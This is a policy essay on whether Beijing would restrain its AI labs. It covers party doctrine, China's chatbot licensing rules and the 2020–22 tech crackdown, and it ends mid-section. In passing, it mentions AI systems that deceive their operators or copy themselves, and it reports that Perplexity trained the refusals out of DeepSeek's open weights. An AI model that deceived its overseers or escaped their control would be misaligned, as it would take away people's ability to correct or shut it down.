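# Regime security and whether Beijing would restrain its own AI labs

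## What regime security means and how it could limit AI labs

Regime security means the survival in power of a country's rulers. In China the rulers are the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, and Party documents call regime security "political security". The Party governs through a party-state, which consists of the Party and the government, army and courts it directs. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the party-state has had to decide how much freedom to give China's AI labs. An AI lab is any organisation that trains large general-purpose models, whether a private start-up, a division of a large company or a state-run institute.

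A party that puts its rule above economic growth and military strength may well have its own reasons to limit its AI labs, even when no one forces it to. It is less clear that those reasons extend to limiting how powerful the models become. Many Americans who work on AI policy assume that Beijing would not restrain its labs voluntarily. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the American lab Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Party would pull ahead. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the passage and objects that nobody in Washington could name a lead large enough to make slowing down acceptable. The debate over slowing down changes if Beijing has its own reasons to hold its labs back.

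### Political security in Xi Jinping's doctrine

Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, set out the current doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. He called it "holistic" because it extended national security to eleven fields, including territory, the army, culture, information and the environment. In the official English text, Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), he called the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task", economic security the "foundation", and military security one of several "means of guarantee".

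Those phrases alone do not quite make a ranking, since a reader could put the people's security on top. *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, written ten years later by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is clearer. It calls political security the lifeline of national security and its highest form, says officials must put it first, and divides it into the security of state power, of the political system and of ideology. If only the Party can keep the people safe, as its leaders hold, then protecting its rule comes before everything else. On that logic, the economy supports the political order and the army guards it. The legislature had already put the formula into law in the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). In China Daily's English version, Article 3 lists the roles in the same order, and Article 4 requires all national security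 work to follow the Party's leadership.

Days after the speech, Shen (2014), in *Framing China's National Security*, concluded that Xi had put political security at the core and that the government would see domestic factors as its main challenge for decades. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, also treats the primacy of regime security as central to the concept, and gives an example of how it can undercut other goals. While Premier Li Qiang was courting foreign business at the China Development Forum, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and security service, published a warning about espionage by foreign consultancies. Greitens allows that this may have been poor coordination between agencies.

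The strongest rival reading is that the ranking is rhetorical, and that in practice leaders trade security against growth like anyone else. Xi called development the foundation of security in the 2014 speech. In an article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Chen (2026) called development the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority" in the same sentence, and warned that security without development cannot last. If the leadership thinks this way, falling behind in AI is itself a danger to the Party. Leaders who mean the ranking literally will accept large economic losses to keep control, while leaders who treat it as rhetoric will impose limits mostly where they do little economic harm. One recent episode favours the rhetorical reading. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the top leadership reconsidered how tightly to control technology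 companies because ChatGPT had exposed a gap with the United States, soon after its crackdown on those companies in 2020–2022.

### Who decides, and which labs are affected

A small group of Party leaders sits at the top of AI policymaking, and the ministries below them write the rules. The table mostly follows Sheehan's account. He warns that turf wars inside the system are hard to see from abroad and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

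| Body | Role in AI |
| --- | --- |
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Set the overall direction; individual members oversee particular agencies |
| Central Party commissions, including those for national security, cyberspace, and science and technology | Steer and approve policy in their fields |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of models |
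| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Leads on industrial uses and does technical work for the CAC's rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on science and funds large projects |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls |
| Ministry of Public Security | Handles law enforcement |
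| MSS | Gathers intelligence; takes part in tests for cyber vulnerabilities |
| Provincial governments | Run local AI programmes |

The CAC has an unusually direct link to China's top leaders. It doubles as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Science policy has also moved closer to the Party leadership. The Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, and IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, judges that the research system has almost returned to the centralised, Party-led apparatus of the Cold War.

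The Jamestown Foundation (2025) found that some provincial-level governments, including Beijing's municipal government, have promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, since 2020. But they have little say over security. Greitens describes reforms in 2016–17 that moved authority over local state security bureaus from provincial leaders to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) hierarchy. A province that has invested in a lab therefore has a motive to go easy on it but doesn't control the security service that might investigate it.

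Among the best-known labs, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet companies that train models alongside their other business, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) are younger companies built around AI. There are also state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its processors.

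Because of this dependence, American rules can delay Chinese models, and those delays are easy to mistake for restraint by Beijing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the overseas computing power that Chinese companies can rent. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late by then, and one source told Reuters that the rule could push it into 2027. Washington would have caused that further delay, so it would not be evidence of what Beijing would choose.

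### Three motives for holding labs back

The Party controls information mainly by controlling publishers and internet platforms, which must remove what it forbids. A chatbot writes a fresh answer for every user, and no editor reads it first. Regulators cannot check the answers, but they can test the model and block its release until it passes. Sheehan says that this concern about controlling information was the core motivation for the CAC's rules on generative AI. Fabricated video adds to the concern. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the New York Times that a fake announcement by Xi could sow chaos (carried in Spanish by Infobae as *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros*, 2026). Because officials fear the effect on the public, a very powerful model that the public never uses gives them much less to worry about in this respect.

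Another, older worry is the rise of rival centres of power. The founder of a leading lab could come to hold a great deal of money, data on hundreds of millions of people, and a technology that ministries and the army need, and could then bargain with officials or refuse them. The Party can forestall this by taking a share in the company, choosing who runs it, restricting its investors or stopping its staff from leaving the country. It can do all of this without taking any view on whether AI is dangerous. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was already raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with Tencent among the backers. For now, though, Xi seems to see the companies as useful instruments. At a Politburo study session in April 2025 he called for an "enterprise-led" system of innovation, which Geopolitechs' *China Sets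 Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes as the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of that approach.

Uncontrollable AI would threaten the Party more directly. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The police can detain a defiant founder, but they have no similar power over software that copies itself or deceives its operators. Leaders who took this danger seriously could cap the power of new models, or forbid a training run until its developers had shown that they could control the result. Xi told the same study session that AI brings "unprecedented" risks and must stay under "effective control". But in Party usage, "control" can just as easily mean the Party's control over the people who build and use AI. Chen's essay of September 2026 on AI and political security is closer to this second meaning.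 Bloomberg's report, in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), describes him as concerned mainly with political control, foreign threats and rivalry between states. However, two bodies under the CAC gave loss of human control a significant place in a 2025 risk framework, which is evidence of concern, though at a lower level than the Politburo.

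### Four kinds of limit

Governments can limit a lab in different ways, and a strict rule of one kind may leave it otherwise free.

An output limit is a rule on what a model may say or do for users. The main Chinese example is the CAC's requirement that companies register chatbots and submit them to tests before release.

An ownership limit is a rule or pressure on who owns, runs, funds or may leave a lab, such as an order to a foreign buyer to hand back a Chinese company. A company that loses a foreign owner can still raise money. For example, Manus, which makes AI agents, raised $500 million after its split from the American company Meta, according to Peng.

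A transfer limit is a rule on sending models, code or know-how abroad. In July 2026, unnamed sources told reporters that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access to the best Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The export controls that the government proposed in October cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, but they look milder than the July talks implied. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing wants closer oversight when a company licenses the underlying technology or installs it on servers abroad.

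A capability limit restricts how powerful a model developers may train, for instance by capping the computing power used in one training run. A mutual slowdown between the United States and China would need such limits, because both countries could censor chatbots and guard their exports while racing as fast as before.

The closest thing to a capability limit in China so far is a reduction in the hacking skills of released models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities in the autumn of 2026, after the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report no limit on what any of these companies may train.

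### Restraint without an outside enforcer

Self-enforcing restraint is a limit that a government keeps without any outside body compelling it, because it believes breaking the limit would leave it worse off. A restaurant owner whose kitchen is never inspected may still throw away fish of doubtful freshness because making customers ill could put her out of business. Her restraint is dependable as long as she believes this, and it weakens if she comes to think that customers would never trace the illness to her kitchen.

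The CAC can enforce a limit on Alibaba, but nobody can compel the Politburo, so a limit on the party-state as a whole lasts only while its leaders want it. This is also why Sheehan expects the important steps on AI safety to be domestic for now, with few of the form "We do X because you've promised to do it too."

A government that limits private labs may still pursue the technology itself. It could ban companies from training models above a certain size and move their chips and engineers to a state institute that trains larger ones. This would satisfy two of the motives, because the public could not use a model kept inside a ministry and a state institute has no billionaire founder. Only the fear of uncontrollable AI would remain, since a system that escapes its operators is dangerous whoever employs them. Even that fear could lead to a state programme if leaders trust their own scientists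 more than they trust entrepreneurs.

Chinese leaders show no sign of wanting to forgo advanced AI. The Jamestown Foundation describes a strategy aimed at "sovereign control of general intelligence" and notes that the government's AI+ plan of August 2025 set targets linked to AGI. Xi told officials to "firmly seize the initiative" in AI at the same study session where he spoke of unprecedented risks. Chen's *Qiushi* article presents high technology as a main battlefield between great powers.

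Whether a past limit counts as evidence that Beijing would hold back its own AI depends on the answers to a few questions:

- Which motive lay behind it?
- Which kind of limit was it?
- What did it cost, and who paid?
- How much leaked, through evasion, foreign suppliers or lax local officials?
- Did the state keep a version for itself?

The cutback in cyber abilities shows why the last of these is the hardest to answer. The timing suggests that the motive was the proposed export ban, and so a fear of hostile use more than of losing control of the models. The changes affected released products and were a sacrifice for Alibaba, which withheld the weights (the trained parameters that let anyone download and run a model) of its newest flagship, although few model families have been downloaded more. Leakage was considerable, because nobody can recall the open weights that Chinese labs had already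 published. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The companies may also have kept the models as they were before the cuts, and the MSS already takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It would be surprising if the ministry had no interest in the originals, but Ding and Anderson do not report that it has them.

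## Licensing chatbots: control over what AI may say

China's rules on chatbots are much older than the cutback in cyber abilities, and the government has published most of them. They show what the Party does when AI threatens its control of information.

### From the draft to the final measures

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it under the title *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The draft required every chatbot answer to be "true and accurate" and to reflect the "Socialist Core Values", the Party's official list of civic virtues. Companies would bear a producer's responsibility for whatever their models generated, even in products that other firms built on those models through a programming interface. They would also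 have to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and collect users' real identities. If a model gave a forbidden answer, the company would have three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.

No lab could have met these terms literally, because a language model generates text by predicting likely words and will sometimes state falsehoods however carefully its developers train it. Jane Cai covered the draft for the South China Morning Post that April, under a headline about AI developers learning to dance in shackles. The fines, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), were small for a company like Alibaba, but officials could also order a service to close.

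The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are China's first binding regulation on generative AI, according to Guarini Global, a law and technology programme at New York University. The Cyberspace Administration of China adopted the text on 23 May, the month the public consultation ended, and issued it with six other agencies on 10 July. The final version, which was much softer than the consultation draft, took effect on 15 August.

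| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, August 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Research and development as well as public services | Public services only; research and in-house use are exempt |
| Truth of answers | Answers must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure accuracy and objectivity | Companies must take effective measures to improve both |
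| Forbidden answers | Prevent a repeat within three months | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' real identity | Companies must collect it | No such article |
| Fines | 10,000–100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None of their own; warnings and suspension remain |

The political core survived. The final text still contains the Socialist Core Values, the ban on inciting subversion and the producer's responsibility.

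The NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose job is to promote growth and research, were among the agencies that signed the final text. Their involvement fits Sheehan's account that the leadership worried about falling behind after ChatGPT. Alternatively, the CAC may simply have dropped demands that no company could meet, as regulators in many countries do after a consultation. Either way, officials relaxed the duties that would have slowed development and kept the ones about politics.

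The exemption for work not offered to the public matters most to whether Beijing would restrain its labs. Companies, universities and state institutes may train and use any model internally without registering it under these measures. The draft's wording would have given the CAC some legal authority over the labs' research, but the agency dropped it within a few months.

### What a lab must do before release

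Article 17 of the final measures requires a security assessment and registration for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. The duty therefore depends on a chatbot's reach among the public rather than its capability, so a very powerful model that only engineers use does not need registration.

Technical standards set out the detailed requirements. The first was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, ties it to the Article 17 assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) became the national version and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its serial number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But its stated purpose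 is to support registration, so a lab that ignored it would probably struggle to get a chatbot approved.

Before collecting training data from a source such as a discussion forum, a lab must take a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the lab may not collect from that source. After collecting, it must sample again and apply the same limit. It must then filter the remaining data using keyword lists, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual spot checks. Any foreign data must be combined with domestic data in a "reasonable" mix, which the standard does not define.

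What counts as illegal and unhealthy comes from a list of 31 risks, in five groups:

- Eight concern the Socialist Core Values. They include inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and spreading terrorism, pornography or harmful falsehoods.
- Nine cover discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or leaking trade secrets.
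- Seven protect individuals, for instance against defamation and misuse of their personal information.
- Two apply only to sensitive services such as medical or financial information, where answers may be inaccurate or useless.

The first four groups, 29 risks in all, define the content that labs must remove from training data. Much of the list would be familiar to an EU lawyer. The few political items come first and weigh more in the tests. The keyword list, for example, must have at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other risks. None of the 31 risks involves biological weapons, hacking or a model that escapes its operators' control.

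During training, the lab must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It can do this by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples that people have written or marked. At least one reviewer has to approve every example that the lab uses to teach safe answers. The lab also builds its own banks of test questions, in every language and medium that the service supports, and runs the model against them. These are the main thresholds:

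| Check | Minimum |
| --- | --- |
| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items per medium, 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data, 98% clean |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Bank of test questions | 2,000 questions, updated monthly |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions sampled, 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 sampled, 95% refused |
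| Questions the model must answer | 500 in the bank, 300 sampled, no more than 5% refused |

Under the 2024 document, the lab sends the CAC its assessment report with its application, and the CAC also runs its own tests on models. After approval, the lab must employ people to monitor the service, suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and reassess the model after any important update.

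The standard seems manageable for labs, though how hard it is to meet depends on how strictly officials apply it. Each lab writes its own test questions and may fail 100 of 1,000. Many of the official checks consist of reading the company's records. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax are listed among the standard's drafters, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese labs compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

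Regulators also seem to have dropped some rules that would have hurt AI companies. The 2024 document barred labs from training on any information that China blocks under its internet laws. Read broadly, that would rule out Wikipedia and much of the foreign press. It also required companies that built chatbots on someone else's model to choose one that had already registered, which in practice shut out foreign models. Neither clause is in the main text of the 2025 standard, which calls only for companies to disclose which underlying model they use. Another standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, may contain something similar. Officials finalised it in April 2025, but CSET had not found a full public version of the final text when it translated the draft.

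The 2024 document also told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or threshold for these risks, and the warning is also missing from the main text of the 2025 standard. These risks now appear mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets no conditions for release. The binding rules therefore still include detailed tests for speech but no longer include their one general warning about dangerous abilities.

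### Human-like chatbots

A chatbot that plays a friend or a lover can influence its users without stating anything forbidden. The CAC had this in mind from the start, since its 2023 draft told companies to prevent excessive reliance on chatbots and addiction to them. Under the 2025 standard, services open to children must let guardians set limits, for instance on hours of use.

Separate interim measures on human-like AI interaction have applied since 15 July 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly on AI from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, lists them among that month's legal changes. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the custom human-like agents on their services as the date approached. The measures therefore burdened two of the largest companies in the market, which were ready to withdraw a product that people used.

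Protecting children is a simpler explanation here than political control, although a person who trusts a chatbot as a friend may also trust it about politics. The published cases support the child-protection explanation. The CAC's examples of penalties in September 2026 included cases against sites whose AI agents had sexually explicit profiles or dialogue, or other content harmful to minors.

### Enforcement campaigns

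The CAC enforces its rules partly through registration and partly through periodic clean-up campaigns. Press reports of one campaign's results go back to a release of 20 June 2025 by the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the CAC's Party name. According to Jiang's (2025) summary of the release, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, since April officials had cleared more than 960,000 illegal or irregular items, dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and acted against 3,700 accounts.

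The campaign was aimed mainly at deepfakes, cloned voices and unlabelled AI content, so the total is a poor measure of political censorship. The local figures also don't add up to the national total, evidently because different offices count different things. TechNode (2025) reported about a week earlier that Shanghai's regulator alone had overseen the removal of more than 820,000 posts, which would leave only 140,000 for the rest of China. In Zhejiang, platforms had intercepted 25.5 million items and user queries, many times the national total.

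The 2026 campaign went further into the labs' own work. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the CAC planned to examine whether companies had registered their large models, how they reviewed safety, and whether their training data were secure. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that in the first phase, by 6 July, the authorities had taken down more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, about 6 million pieces of content and nine illegal open-source datasets, and had suspended over 26,000 accounts. It also reports that DeepSeek had added software to detect anomalies in the data it collected, and that Zhipu had built a model to audit images as well as text.

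In September the CAC announced a further 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These figures probably cover only the second phase, since two of them are lower than July's. The CAC said that the developers of Doubao, Qwen and other leading chatbots had tightened their review of training data and output, but it published no test results to support this. The campaigns show that officials were still working to enforce the measures three years after they took effect.

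### What the rules do to a model's answers

A company can keep a chatbot away from a forbidden subject by leaving the subject out of the training data, training the model to refuse or give the official line, or running a separate filter over the conversation that blocks an answer before the user sees it. The standard's 90% threshold applies to what the model itself generates, before any filter. A lab can't pass by adding a keyword filter to an uncensored model, so it has to build some of the censorship into the model.

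Chinese chatbots often decline or deflect questions about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, which American chatbots answer. But the standard also limits refusals. A model fails if it refuses more than 5% of the questions it must answer, which include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". The regulator wants models to discuss Chinese politics in acceptable terms. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, argues that political requirements increasingly enter the design of AI systems themselves, beyond the older censorship of media and platforms.

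This makes censorship hard to measure. Researchers have to put the same political questions to Chinese and foreign models, because every lab trains its models to refuse something. Counting refusals misses fluent answers that leave out the main fact, so researchers also have to grade the answers, preferably in both Chinese and English. The results also depend on whether they use the company's app, which has the outer filter, or a downloaded copy, which does not. A low refusal rate on a Chinese model may just mean that its developers have met the 5% limit.

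Whether the filtering makes the models less capable is harder still to establish. A clean experiment would train the same model once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data, and no company has much reason to pay for a second full-scale training run. Indirect evidence suggests that the loss of capability is small. Human Rights in China itself notes that Chinese systems have beaten the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on certain benchmarks. Most widely used benchmarks test mathematics, programming or scientific knowledge, and the filters mostly remove other material. The loss could be larger in history, law or foreign affairs, where a model needs the sources that a 5% cut-off would tend to exclude, but it would hardly show up on a coding test.

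### The gap for open weights

Much of this control disappears when a lab publishes a model's weights. The outer filter runs on the company's servers, so it isn't included in the download. The model keeps the refusals its developers trained into it, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train them out. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 and published the altered version.

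The rules barely reach models that people download and run themselves. The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interface, for either people or programs. Publishing a model's weights does not clearly fit that definition. The standard does cover models that a company installs on phones and other devices. These must be activated through official channels, carry their own keyword lists, and update the lists whenever the device is online. Seven such services for phones completed registration in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. But when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, there is no provider to enforce these requirements.

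Officials have not treated the gap as an emergency. In July 2026 the industry ministry cited more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-source models as a sign of the country's growing capacity for innovation (Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026)). One explanation is that officials care mainly about mass audiences, and few people will run and alter a model themselves. Another is that many of the downloads happen abroad, where the Party gains influence from them and the Chinese public never sees the altered versions. Both explanations fit a motive of controlling information, whereas leaders who mainly feared what powerful models can do would have found it much harder to celebrate the downloads.

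### A heavy burden or a cheap one

On one view, the rules are a heavy burden on Chinese labs. A company has to check its data twice, review every safety example by hand, keep thousands of keywords and questions up to date, and wait for approval before it can launch. Its American rivals do not need a licence to release a chatbot. The delay may matter more than the labour, since a model can fall behind within months. The burden is heavier for a start-up than for Alibaba, because the keyword list must have 10,000 entries whether the company has fifty employees or a hundred thousand.

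The opposing view is that the rules burdened the labs little and left them free to catch up, and the sector's growth supports it. China Daily's *Nation's AI products expand onto global stage* (2025) reported that 346 generative AI services had registered by March 2025, and China Daily put the number at over 700 by that December. Chinese AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85% in a year, with 382 million of them on ByteDance's Doubao (TechNode (2026)). The approval counts leave out companies that gave up or waited, and nobody knows how fast the apps would have grown without the rules. Still, a licensing system that seriously held back the industry would be unlikely to double its approvals in nine months.

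The licensing rules seem to place only a light burden on the leading labs, partly because they all face the same rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a censored Chinese chatbot competes at home only with other censored chatbots. Abroad, it competes with American models and the rules do not apply, although it usually keeps the training it received to pass the test. A limit on computing power, by contrast, would weaken every Chinese lab against foreign rivals in every market, as well as any ministry or army unit that relied on the labs' models.

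The CAC imposed these rules without any request from abroad, while the leadership was anxious about the American lead, and it has kept enforcing them as Chinese labs narrowed the gap. This makes them a real case of self-enforcing restraint. They also cover training, through the filtering of data and the tuning of answers. But they set no limit on a model's size, computing power or abilities, and regulators tended to remove clauses that threatened to slow the labs seriously. The rules mostly restrict other people's freedom to publish. Because they exempt systems that the public never uses, the party-state gave up nothing it might want to build for itself.

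## Ant Group and the 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies

The licensing rules govern what a chatbot may say but place few limits on the people who own it. Between late 2020 and 2022, Beijing acted against the owners of technology companies. It blocked Ant Group's stock market listing, fined other companies billions of yuan, and pushed the ride-hailing company Didi to delist from the New York Stock Exchange. Very little of this concerned AI, but the companies affected included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which now train large models. The episode is the best evidence of what the Party will give up to keep private founders from becoming a rival power, if that was its aim.

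### Jack Ma's speech and the cancelled share sale

Jack Ma co-founded the online retailer Alibaba in 1999 and became the best-known businessman in China. He also controlled Ant, an Alibaba affiliate that ran the payment app Alipay and had built a huge lending business on top of it. Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and expected to raise about $35 billion, which would have been the largest public share sale in history (Hackett 2020, *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO*).

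On 24 October, the day after Ant settled the price of its shares, Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. According to Interconnected's unofficial English translation, *Jack Ma Bund Finance Summit Speech*, he accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they relied on collateral. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, to a seniors' club whose medicine would harm a young financial system. He said many regulators had removed the risk from their own departments and left the whole economy exposed. He quoted Xi twice to support his case and admitted that he had hesitated to speak. Mowbray (2020) reported in *Social Media Applauds Jack Ma's Detailed Critique of China's Financial Sector* that the hashtag "Jack Ma dares say it" was still trending two days later.

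On 2 November the central bank and three other agencies summoned Ma and Ant's two most senior executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders put up at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. A day later the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology, and concluded that Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing. Ant then suspended the Hong Kong half of the listing. Shares in Alibaba, which owned about a third of Ant, fell almost 9% in New York, NDTV reported in *Alibaba shares fall after China suspends Ant Group's IPO listing*.

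Barrett (2021) writes that Xi personally stopped Ant Group's listing. The claim comes from the Wall Street Journal, which attributed it to unnamed officials. No published Chinese document confirms it.

### Alibaba and Didi

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the antitrust agency, then raided Alibaba itself on 24 December 2020. To punish a company for abuse of dominance under the anti-monopoly law, SAMR has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and identify the abusive conduct. It found that since 2015 Alibaba had required merchants to "choose one from two", which barred shops on Alibaba's sites from also selling on a rival's. On 10 April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of the company's 2019 revenue in China, according to China Justice Observer's *Alibaba Fined CNY 18.2 Billion for Anti-monopoly Violations*.

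Such cases are hard to prove, but a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) suggests that SAMR used the abuse-of-dominance article because it allows the heaviest fine, up to 10% of annual sales. Alibaba had 60 days to appeal but accepted the penalty at once, as JURIST reported in *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021). Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking antitrust fine* reports that on 12 April financial regulators told Ant to correct its conduct in payments, and that on 13 April SAMR called in 34 of the largest internet companies and gave them a month to correct their practices.

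Didi was targeted by a different agency, the CAC. The company raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021, at a valuation of about $70 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Didi forced its way from Beijing to New York*. It had reportedly gone ahead despite a warning from regulators (the case is discussed in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision*, 2022). On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app and, on 9 July, another 25 apps, according to Caixin Global's *How Didi's Rush to Raise Funds in U.S. Backfired* (2021). Didi's shares fell by as much as 30% before trading opened on 6 July, a loss of about $22 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors wipe $22 billion from Didi's market cap as shares plunge* (2021).

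Didi announced in December that it would leave the New York exchange. In July 2022 the CAC fined it 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for illegally collecting customers' information since 2015 and for handling data in ways that endangered national security. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the fine at more than 4% of annual revenue. The CAC also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, a million yuan each, a small sum for either of them but one that showed managers were personally answerable for the company's conduct.

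When the CAC opened its review of Didi, its published rules mainly covered operators of critical infrastructure that bought network equipment, and Didi did not fit them well. The agency later rewrote the rules, and since February 2022 any platform holding personal data on more than a million users has had to pass a review before listing abroad.

### Controls inside the companies

A company can pay a fine and carry on as before. Other measures changed who could make decisions.

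Financial regulators required Ant to restructure. The company had to apply to become a financial holding company, which would bring it under the central bank's supervision and capital rules, and had to move its consumer loans into a separate licensed lender. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou, where Ant is based, took 10% of that lender. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control. He had never owned most of the shares, but agreements with other shareholders had given him more than half of the votes. The new arrangement left him with about 6%. Ant presented the change as better corporate governance, and regulators published no order requiring it. The change meant Ant would have to wait before it could list on a Chinese exchange, because those exchanges require a waiting period after a change of control.

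The state gained influence over other companies cheaply through "golden shares", very small stakes, usually 1%, that carry special rights. China's media regulator advised state groups in 2016 to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, Angela Zhang, a legal scholar of Chinese regulation, said that such stakes in the social media company Sina and in ByteDance had let the government appoint a director and veto important corporate decisions.

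On 4 January 2023, an arm of the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. A new director with the same name as a CAC official joined the subsidiary's board that day, The Standard reported in *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent*. A state media group from Zhejiang took 1% of a second Alibaba unit, which belongs to the video site Youku, according to Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*. Tencent tried to negotiate over who would hold its share. A person close to the company told the Irish Times that it wanted a government body from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into other companies.

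These stakes were in units that carry video, news and web browsing, so they were probably meant more to control information than to curb founders. But a director with a veto can do both. The state's later investment in DeepSeek could give it the same kind of leverage.

Party organisations are older and more widespread. The Party's constitution requires one wherever three or more members work, and company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee usually has no such formal power, but it gives the Party information and a say in promotions. It is hard to know how much this restrains a founder. The People's Daily disclosed in 2018 that Ma was a Party member, and Alibaba had a Party committee long before his speech.

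### Why the leadership acted

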